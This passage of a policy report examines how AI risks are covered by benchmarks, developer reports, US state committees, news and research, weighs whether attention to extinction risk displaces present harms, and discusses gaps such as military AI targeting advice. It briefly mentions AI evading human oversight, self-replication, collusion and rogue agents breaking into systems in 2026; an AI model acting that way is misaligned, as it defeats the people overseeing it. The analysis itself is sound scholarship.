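Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, show a different imbalance. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code of practice asks developers to consider. The researchers started with the benchmarks that five large developers reported using, left out pure coding and mathematics tests, and added a newer expert-written exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, which the researchers used to choose an AI model to label the rest. A question could count towards more than one capability or tendency.

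On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make things up, 31.2% tested reliability and 17.2% tested discriminatory bias. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the headings under the code's four systemic risks.

| Systemic risk | Share of questions | Where most of the questions came from | Questions on the core ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | False statements, bias | 642 on manipulating or deceiving people |
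| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | Harmful use in general, lawbreaking | 17 on such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawbreaking | 31 on cyberattack |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Conflict with human values | None on evading human oversight |

Five headings had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and coordination failures between them.

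The 88.2% is less reassuring than it looks. Prandi and colleagues counted a wrong answer to an exam question as a false statement, and false statements as part of manipulation. Most of the 844 questions under loss of control tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and only 31 remain without the heading that contains them. A single benchmark supplied 96.4% of the questions about bias, so bias is also less well covered than it appears.

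The zeros should be read with the same care. The researchers found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic used a specialist biosecurity test that was not among the six benchmarks. They left out confidential testing by outside evaluators because they wanted to examine the evidence companies publicly relied on. RepliBench had been public for months when their paper appeared in August 2025. The study shows that the best-known benchmarks were a poor basis for checking the code's risks, but it cannot show that nobody was testing for them.

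Later mappings fill some of the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and reports that most risk categories now have at least one designed mainly for them. But coverage can still be narrow. In one category, all nine benchmarks run in isolated environments with limited tools, and only two measure safety and usefulness together. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds them heavily concentrated on risks that researchers already know and understand. AISI took part in a review of 445 benchmarks, which concluded that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are meant to.

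The most direct update is an index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026). They selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, including some for loss of control, and sorted them under the same four risks. Because a model may have seen the original items in training, they tested 18 models on reworded versions of each item and on versions set in a realistic workplace. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted only the worst reply to each item.

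Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage remains uneven. A human checker found that 96% of the rewritten items on loss of control still tested the same harm, compared with 67% of those on manipulation. Manipulation, like discrimination, depends on context that a small change can alter. When 21 people tried the public dashboard, only ten said they understood what its scores did not represent.

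The index has no row for discrimination because it follows the code's list of four risks, and the drafters had removed discrimination from that list. So a regulator's classification directly shaped what independent researchers chose to measure. The dashboard shows four grades, with no sign that a fifth was once proposed.

### What developers report about bias

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked outside those four risks in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025). They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison somewhat favors outside evaluations, because the researchers found them by searching for studies of these subjects.

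Developers' average score on bias was 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, but the 2022 average is based on four models and the latest on 11, so single quarters are not very informative. In interviews, one developer said that bias was "very contextual" and that no evaluations existed for it. Another said that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Toxic and offensive content received more attention, partly because it is easier to define and partly because companies fear for their reputations.

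Reuel and colleagues also looked at joint evaluations by AISI and similar bodies, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. By then, government testers and social impact researchers were working on largely separate questions.

### Eighteen American states

US state governments examined AI with a different emphasis. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees on AI and that 18 had published reports between 2020 and 2025. They compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, which classifies more than 700 risks drawn from 65 mostly academic documents, and counted every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly.

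| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

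Researchers and states agreed on discrimination and misinformation, but researchers often listed catastrophic misuse and AI with its own goals, which states rarely or never did. States paid more attention to systems that work worse for some groups and to decisions that nobody can explain. There are only 18 state reports, so one more mention changes a figure by almost six percentage points. The repository also draws on documents written to catalogue risks, so it naturally contains more risks than the state reports, some of which are only five pages long.

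AISI, the British institute, published 18 posts on autonomy, alignment and control and none devoted to bias, while most of the state committees discussed discrimination and none mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The states' duties explain much of this difference, since a state runs schools, welfare offices and police forces and has little responsibility for defence against biological weapons. Most of the state reports also appeared before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

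The reports discussed discrimination despite industry's involvement. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues instead see industry's influence in reports that discussed AI's benefits at greater length than its risks and described its adoption as inevitable. The committees typically proposed risk assessments to deal with bias and seldom considered whether an agency should decline to use a system at all.

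## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The British testers worried about loss of control, while the American state committees worried about bias. People focused on one of these risks often blame those focused on the other for the neglect of their own subject.

Critics of the existential risk frame call it a distraction. A parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a hearing has room for only a few witnesses, which fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account of limited capacity. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay, makes a similar point about attention and lists surveillance, disinformation and military misuse among the problems that get less of it. On this view, an hour that a committee spends on extinction is an hour it does not spend on workers dismissed by an algorithm or families wrongly accused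 of benefit fraud. These people usually have the least access to officials, so they are the first to be left out. Large companies gain, because rules about future systems cost them little today and the builders of those systems become the obvious experts.

Some people who worry about extinction rank it above present harms. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Max Tegmark, a witness at the European Parliament in 2022. When an interviewer raised dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva, who writes about harm to Black people, objects that such a ranking depends on who decides what counts as a catastrophe.

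People worried about catastrophic risks have the opposite complaint, that forums keep putting off discussion of those risks because present harms are easier to document. Discrimination and job losses come with victims, court cases and statistics. A catastrophe that has never happened has none of these, so a committee that asks for the same kind of proof will always find the present harm more convincing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, applies an ordinary rule of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. If the chance that AI would kill all eight billion people were one in a thousand, the expected toll would be eight million lives. Critics can answer that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and much of the dispute about distraction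 is over that probability.

Delay may also do more harm with catastrophic risks. A bank can correct an unfair credit model and compensate the applicants it refused, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Without such indicators, a legislature that plans to act once the danger is closer may not be able to tell when that is.

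Concerns about extinction and present harms may not have to compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems can worsen other existential risks. An opinion piece in TIME notes that independent audits have already found bias in facial recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but think extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance.

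Concern about extinction and concern about present harms may compete for some resources but not others. Discussing extinction could, for example, leave a committee less time for present harms without changing what the public worries about or what scientists study.

### Headlines and public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 other Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, with short introductions. Others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences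 in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential risk headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the adjustment about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

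| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (p below 0.01), February | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01), February | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37), May | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051), May | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

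The headlines made people more convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Concern about immediate harms mostly held steady or rose. Participants in every group, including the control group, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the threshold. The larger June experiment did not find a similar fall. The published figures for June imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not a very small one. All the June participants were American, so nobody has retested the May result on British participants, who made up half of the May sample.

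These experiments provide little evidence about committees. Participants could give every risk a high score, but a chair with three witness seats has to leave somebody out. Participants also read the headlines once, for a few minutes, while officials hear from the same advisers and lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

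Warnings about extinction may also motivate people too little to dominate public debate. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against catastrophic risk have more reason than their critics to worry about the public's priorities.

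### The distraction argument, step by step

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews and restated it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

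Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm about extinction, and extra investment could pay for work on either extinction risk or present harms. This step of the argument fails unless someone can show that fear of extinction attracted investors.

On the influence of executives, Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement that put extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco and energy companies were powerful in policy debates even though they usually played dangers down, so wealth may also explain AI companies' access. This is a good general explanation, but it fits Bletchley less well, because the hosts' definition of the problem helped make developers the main experts there.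 The extinction frame does not always favour industry most, since companies had a larger share of the speakers at Schumer's national security forum than at the doomsday forum.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies steer public discussion towards the future. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. The second example is weak, since a company could silence its staff and still prefer to talk about distant dangers. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

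Companies' internal rules fit the distraction argument better. Silva describes the safety frameworks in which developers set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for a model that treats racial groups unequally. Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Under Nvidia's framework, cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination go to an ethics committee.

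When Swoboda and colleagues wrote, the evidence on legislation was against the argument that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The evidence has since become more mixed. Newsom signed a narrower law on the most advanced models in 2025, and Silva cites announcements that year by the governors of California and New York as signs of a political shift towards catastrophic risk.

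Swoboda and colleagues also reject the assumption that the amount of attention is always fixed. Google searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew after extinction became a headline subject in 2023. This evidence covers only the first months, and foundations often take longer to change their priorities. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, a developer worried about present harms might spend its money on removing biased text from its training data, which would do little to stop a more advanced system from escaping control.

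They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but a sceptic can check their reasoning. The conclusion holds for the argument as they reconstructed it, but none of their four effects concerns who gets a witness seat or which harms officials measure, the two areas where a forum's capacity is most limited.

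### What the news reports

If extinction dominated public debate, news coverage should reflect that. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an AI model, to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI. These came from 157 outlets in 27 countries, and an article could count in several categories.

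| Type of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on another harm, only about one article in 14 would have been replaced. The share for existential risk was largest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and smallest in Africa, where the share for societal risks was largest. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%.

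The count leaves out Latin America, articles behind paywalls and articles in other languages. GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of human coders, so Allaham and colleagues reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases the humans had found. The figures also pool almost three years of coverage, so they can't show whether stories on discrimination became rarer in the weeks when extinction led the news, which would be a better test of displacement. The count also gives a front-page warning from a Nobel laureate the same weight as a short item on a faulty chatbot, although a minister is more likely to notice the warning.

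### Two research fields

Researchers who study the two kinds of harm mostly work separately. Those in AI safety study how to align and control advanced systems, while those in AI ethics study fairness, privacy and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped coauthorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that combined the two. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

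A few prolific authors link the two fields, as they link authors on any subject. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, but the share was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had a mixed record, so moving between the fields is easier than one would expect from the 83% figure.

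*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closer than co-authorship data to measuring whether ethics and safety researchers read each other's work. It compares 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and laboratories. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. An AI model rated how seriously each paper engaged with the other side, and the researchers checked a sample. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other field outright, 26 of them from ethics, so hostility is much rarer in research than the public quarrel suggests.

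Separation between two fields does not show that one is displacing the other. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean one group is taking the other's patients. Showing displacement would require finding a funder that closed a fairness programme to pay for safety work, or scientists who left one field for the other. Neither study tracks money, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say may be the main cause of the hostility.

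Changes in publication over time are a better test. Silva used AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with the following result.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All other subjects | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) |
| Total | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety research overtook ethics research, but ethics papers also grew in number and as a share of all papers, while the combined share of other subjects fell. At the seven general conferences on machine learning and language processing, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2% while the safety share reached 6.4%. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many newcomers, but counts of published papers can't show whether it would have.

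Silva gives stronger evidence that some harms fall outside the safety field. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva's scheme normally classified work on social bias as ethics rather than safety. Silva therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others had found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, worked against speakers of African American English.

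The same data support the opposite complaint, that extinction gets too little attention. Only 28 of the safety papers were about deception by models, controlling uncooperative systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. Most were about how models work inside, attacks on their safeguards, or training them to behave as intended. That work may help prevent a catastrophe, and companies and government institutes publish a good deal elsewhere. Still, the growth of a field called safety does not mean that many scientists have begun to study extinction.

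### Short lists and small rooms

Legislators have not given most of their time to extinction either. One of the US Senate's nine Insight Forums was about doomsday scenarios, and most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern products and uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The complaint that extinction draws attention away from present harms is therefore weak when applied to the public, the press, research as a whole or legislatures in general.

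The case that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms is stronger where officials had to write a short list or invite only a few people. Examples are the EU code's four specified risks, the British institute's choice of tests and the Bletchley guest list that unions and campaigners criticised in their letter. In each case, officials had ready access to people with evidence about one kind of harm, and because the two research fields are separate, those people were less likely to bring evidence about the other kind. But the Paris summit showed that removing extinction from the agenda does not restore attention to the harms it displaced.

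The American state reports and the Paris statement also give some support to the complaint that forums neglect catastrophic risks. But it is not clear that concern for present harms caused the neglect in either case, since the states' own duties and France's wish for investment explain much of it. There is stronger support for the complaint that forums are slow to take up these risks, since a Senate subcommittee treated "rogue" agents as a separate subject only after such agents had broken into real systems in 2026. Whether that was too late is not yet known.

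## Which risks did none of the forums take up?

People who work on a risk usually think officials neglect it, so claims of neglect need a test. In this section, a risk counts as neglected only if at least one of the four forums could have dealt with it, someone asked officials to examine it, and no forum gave it a mandate, a panel or a measure. This test favors the forums because a shared session counts as a panel and a draft rule counts as a measure, even if negotiators later deleted the rule.

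In the table, "examined" means that a forum did at least one of these things. "Mentioned" means that a witness, delegate or document raised the risk and nothing followed. "Excluded by rule" means that a treaty, law or agreed definition keeps the risk out. Congress holds far more hearings than the ones compared earlier, so its "mentioned" and "absent" entries are less certain than those in the other columns.

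| Risk | UN weapons talks in Geneva | EU AI Act | AI summits | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that recommends military targets | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Autonomous weapons in policing | Excluded by rule | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI surveillance by intelligence agencies | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Absent | Mentioned |
| Spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups | Examined, then dropped | Excluded by rule | Absent | Examined |
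| AI in nuclear command | Excluded by rule | Excluded by rule | Absent | Examined |
| Loss of control over AI | Examined, for weapons only | Examined | Examined | Examined |
| AI help with biological or chemical weapons | Excluded by rule | Examined | Examined | Examined |
| Discrimination | Examined, for weapons only | Examined | Examined | Examined |
| Energy use | Excluded by rule | Examined | Examined | Mentioned |
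| Concentration of power in a few companies | Excluded by rule | Absent | Examined | Mentioned |

Seven of the ten risks are marked "examined" for at least one forum. The other three concern a government using AI against people through its army, police or intelligence agencies. Requests to examine these three are documented. Heyns and the ICRC raised police use of autonomous weapons in Geneva, the American Civil Liberties Union warned senators about exemptions for intelligence agencies, and European campaign groups opposed a similar exemption in the AI Act.

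AI in nuclear command has had attention at the highest level, although critics often call it a blind spot. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress wrote into its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out such a decision. These commitments are short and nobody verifies them, but no head of government has made a comparable promise about choosing conventional targets.

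The records show that the forums also addressed energy use, despite claims that they omitted it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and the Paris summit backed an observatory on the subject.

It is less clear whether any forum took up the spread of weapons to armed groups. The December 2025 draft in Geneva had a paragraph telling states not to transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), the chair removed it in September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Armenia asked for later work to cover the transfer and diversion of such weapons. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Brazil expected negotiators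 to return to the issue.

### Advice to a human officer

AI can contribute to a killing without controlling a weapon. Military decision-support systems combine drone footage, intercepted calls and other intelligence, and suggest targets or courses of action to an officer. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), American forces used one such system, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026.

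The best-known earlier reports concern Gaza. Israeli journalists reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

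At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. The journalists' sources put the error rate at about one in ten, so about 100 of those names would be mistakes. An officer could catch them only by spending longer on each name, which would sacrifice much of the speed an army buys such a system for.

The definition drafted by the GGE on LAWS leaves out programs that only recommend targets, because they don't engage targets themselves. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how delegates argued over how wide the definition should be. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Most other states, including Britain and Switzerland, thought that selecting a target already included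 identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the group's work too far. Both versions required the weapon to engage the target by itself, so neither would have covered programs that only give targeting advice.

The version agreed in September 2026 made the boundary more precise. In a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained how delegates should read it. A weapon counts as autonomous if soldiers specify only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack, but not if the soldiers themselves have picked out a particular group, such as one formation of vehicles. On this reading, an officer who accepts a name from a machine's list has picked the target, because the definition does not depend on where the name came from or how long the officer thought about it.

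In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Lundgren and Wood criticise the same wording for covering too much. They point out that debris from a system built to destroy equipment could fall on an inhabited area and kill someone, which would make the system "capable of" causing death. An air defence battery that shoots down missiles might therefore qualify as a lethal autonomous weapon, while software that compiles lists of people to kill would not.

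There is a reasonable legal case for treating AI systems that recommend targets differently from autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a strike is still bound by humanitarian law and must judge whether the target is lawful. When a weapon chooses its own target, it is less clear who made that judgement. But this argument depends on the officer actually making the judgement. The Geneva draft's provision on automation bias covers only autonomous weapons, though the danger is at least as great for an officer with a long list of targets to review and little time.

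### How the wars reached Geneva

Delegates met in March 2026, while American forces were at war with Iran. Varella (2026) connects the meeting to the war in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, an account by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a treaty. A few weeks before the meeting, the US government had pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms of use, which barred the military from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk, but the military kept using Claude in the war.

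During the session the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", which many delegations thought too weak. Varella presents the use of AI in targeting as part of the context for that refusal, and it may have been, but the American position was older than the war. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States already regarded control and judgement as useful guidance but not existing legal requirements.

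The companies separated advice from autonomous action, much as the diplomats did. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's designation. According to Varella, the contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or policy requires human control. Neither company's restriction, as Varella describes it, would stop an officer from asking a model to suggest targets.

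Some participants recognised the gap. In September, Portugal told the group that the legal and ethical framework for military AI was lacking or unclear. When the CCW's review conference opened in November, Rohrbach (2026) wrote in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that AI was already suggesting whom to kill. Rohrbach added that the talks would influence whether it could also decide on attacks and carry them out. The group's new mandate again concerns autonomous weapons.

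### The forums that did discuss it

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The series covers military AI in general, including systems that advise commanders. The *Blueprint for Action* from the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, named decision-support systems in combat among the uses that need particular attention. An independent commission set up by the first summit published its recommendations a year after the Seoul summit.

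REAIM cannot make binding rules, and support for its texts has fallen. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint in Seoul. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but the United States and China did not.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly also asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. They infer that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. This is to be expected after a decade of meetings on that one type of weapon. Many of the submissions nevertheless identified AI that supports decisions to use force as a particular risk, citing shorter times for targeting decisions, loss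 of human control and unintended escalation.

In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to five, with five abstentions, to hold an exchange in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Klare calls it the first of its kind under UN auspices. Government and academic experts described targeting and decision-support systems. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and can magnify a machine's errors. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed any binding measure, the United States did not attend, and participants agreed on little beyond the value of meeting again.

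Targeting advice therefore counts as neglected by the four forums, but not once REAIM and the General Assembly are included. Panels have discussed it, though the UN held its first one 12 years after the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Still, no government has to report how often its officers reject a machine's recommendation, how long they take to decide, or how many recommendations turn out to be wrong. Armies could collect the first two figures from their own records.

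### The exclusion clauses

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military systems. National governments added defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022, and the final Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for any of these purposes.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act covers the border screening model from the opening section if the supplier sells it to both the border police and an intelligence agency, but not a nearly identical version built only for the agency. A military system comes under the Act once the police borrow it for law enforcement.

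The governments' reasons appear in the Act's preamble. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, whose security services have their own operational needs and national rules. For military uses, according to the preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework, particularly where lethal force is involved. The treaty argument is strong for armies but less so for intelligence agencies, since the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The international law argument would be more convincing if a forum were writing international rules on targeting advice.

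The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 made defence one of 11 priority sectors and included AI for command and control. Bruun and colleagues describe this as a departure from the EU's usual separation of military and civilian AI. The EU's industrial policy now promotes the military use of AI, while its main law on AI does not cover it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies acting for them use AI. It excludes matters of national defence because the organisation's 1949 founding statute, in almost the same words, excludes them from all its work.

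The convention's clause on national security is weaker, and including it was more of a choice. Each government can decide whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, including those of its intelligence agencies, but these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Campaign groups objected that an optional duty would do little to restrain the agencies most likely to abuse AI. Governments could reply that several of them, including the United States, would not have signed without the clause, and that other human rights treaties still bind those agencies.

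The UN built the same division into two new bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI. They grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and development, whereas weapons belong to the Assembly's disarmament committee. Leaving out military AI probably also made agreement easier. The Assembly approved the terms without a vote, but five countries voted against its resolution on military AI four months later. Even so, the United States rejected the dialogue a month after the terms were approved, arguing that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation.

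The UN scientific panel is supposed to give every government an independent account of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but it cannot assess the evidence on targeting errors. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves wider subjects to bodies such as the UN panel. Neither gives governments a detailed assessment of AI's use in war.

### Do separate experts explain the gaps?

*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, offers one explanation. International discussion of AI has three branches, covering everyday civilian systems, military systems and the most advanced models, and much of it takes place in separate expert communities. The military discussion began around 2009 among researchers worried about armed robots. Civilian AI entered mainstream debate around 2016, and advanced models drew serious attention only around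 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

This history fits the case of targeting advice quite well. Three groups of experts each have part of the knowledge needed to study it. The military experts organised around robots that act alone, and their forum adopted that definition. Experts on discrimination and automation bias have studied how officials defer to a computer's recommendation in welfare offices and courts, but they mostly work with laws that exclude the military. Specialists in advanced models test whether a system might escape control or help a terrorist, and neither concern covers an officer who uses the system as its makers intended.

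But separation cannot explain why the gap persisted after people had noticed it. The Netherlands chaired the Geneva weapons talks, helped to found REAIM and co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, so at least one government was working on both sides of the divide. The Assembly held the June meeting in Geneva, where diplomats had learned about military AI through the weapons talks. By then the relevant experts were present, and the participants disagreed about whether to accept limits. Chesterman notes that governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments on autonomous weapons as they became more able to deploy them. The United States' absence from the June meeting and Russia's opposition to binding rules suggest that the same is true of AI that advises on targets.

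Chesterman puts more weight on another barrier, the concentration of decisions about advanced AI in a few private companies. This better explains why international rules on how companies develop and release their models are weak than why rules on military targeting are absent. Armies decide how to choose their targets, and in the dispute over Claude the government refused limits that the company wanted. Separate expertise may also be becoming less of an obstacle, because an army can now use the same general-purpose model as a bank or a school. Chesterman thinks the dispute may blur the boundaries between the communities.

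## Was the frame the cause, or were mandates, money and events?

The gap over targeting advice persisted largely because some governments refused to accept limits, and framing does little to explain such refusals. Five other explanations could account for much of what happened in the four forums, and each leads to a different prediction than the framing claim does.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the framing claim predicts |
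|---|---|---|
| Legal mandates limit a forum | Subjects and measures stay the same when the rhetoric changes | Subjects and measures follow the rhetoric, even under one mandate |
| Industry has the most access | Companies take the largest share of seats and meetings under every frame | Their share varies with the frame |
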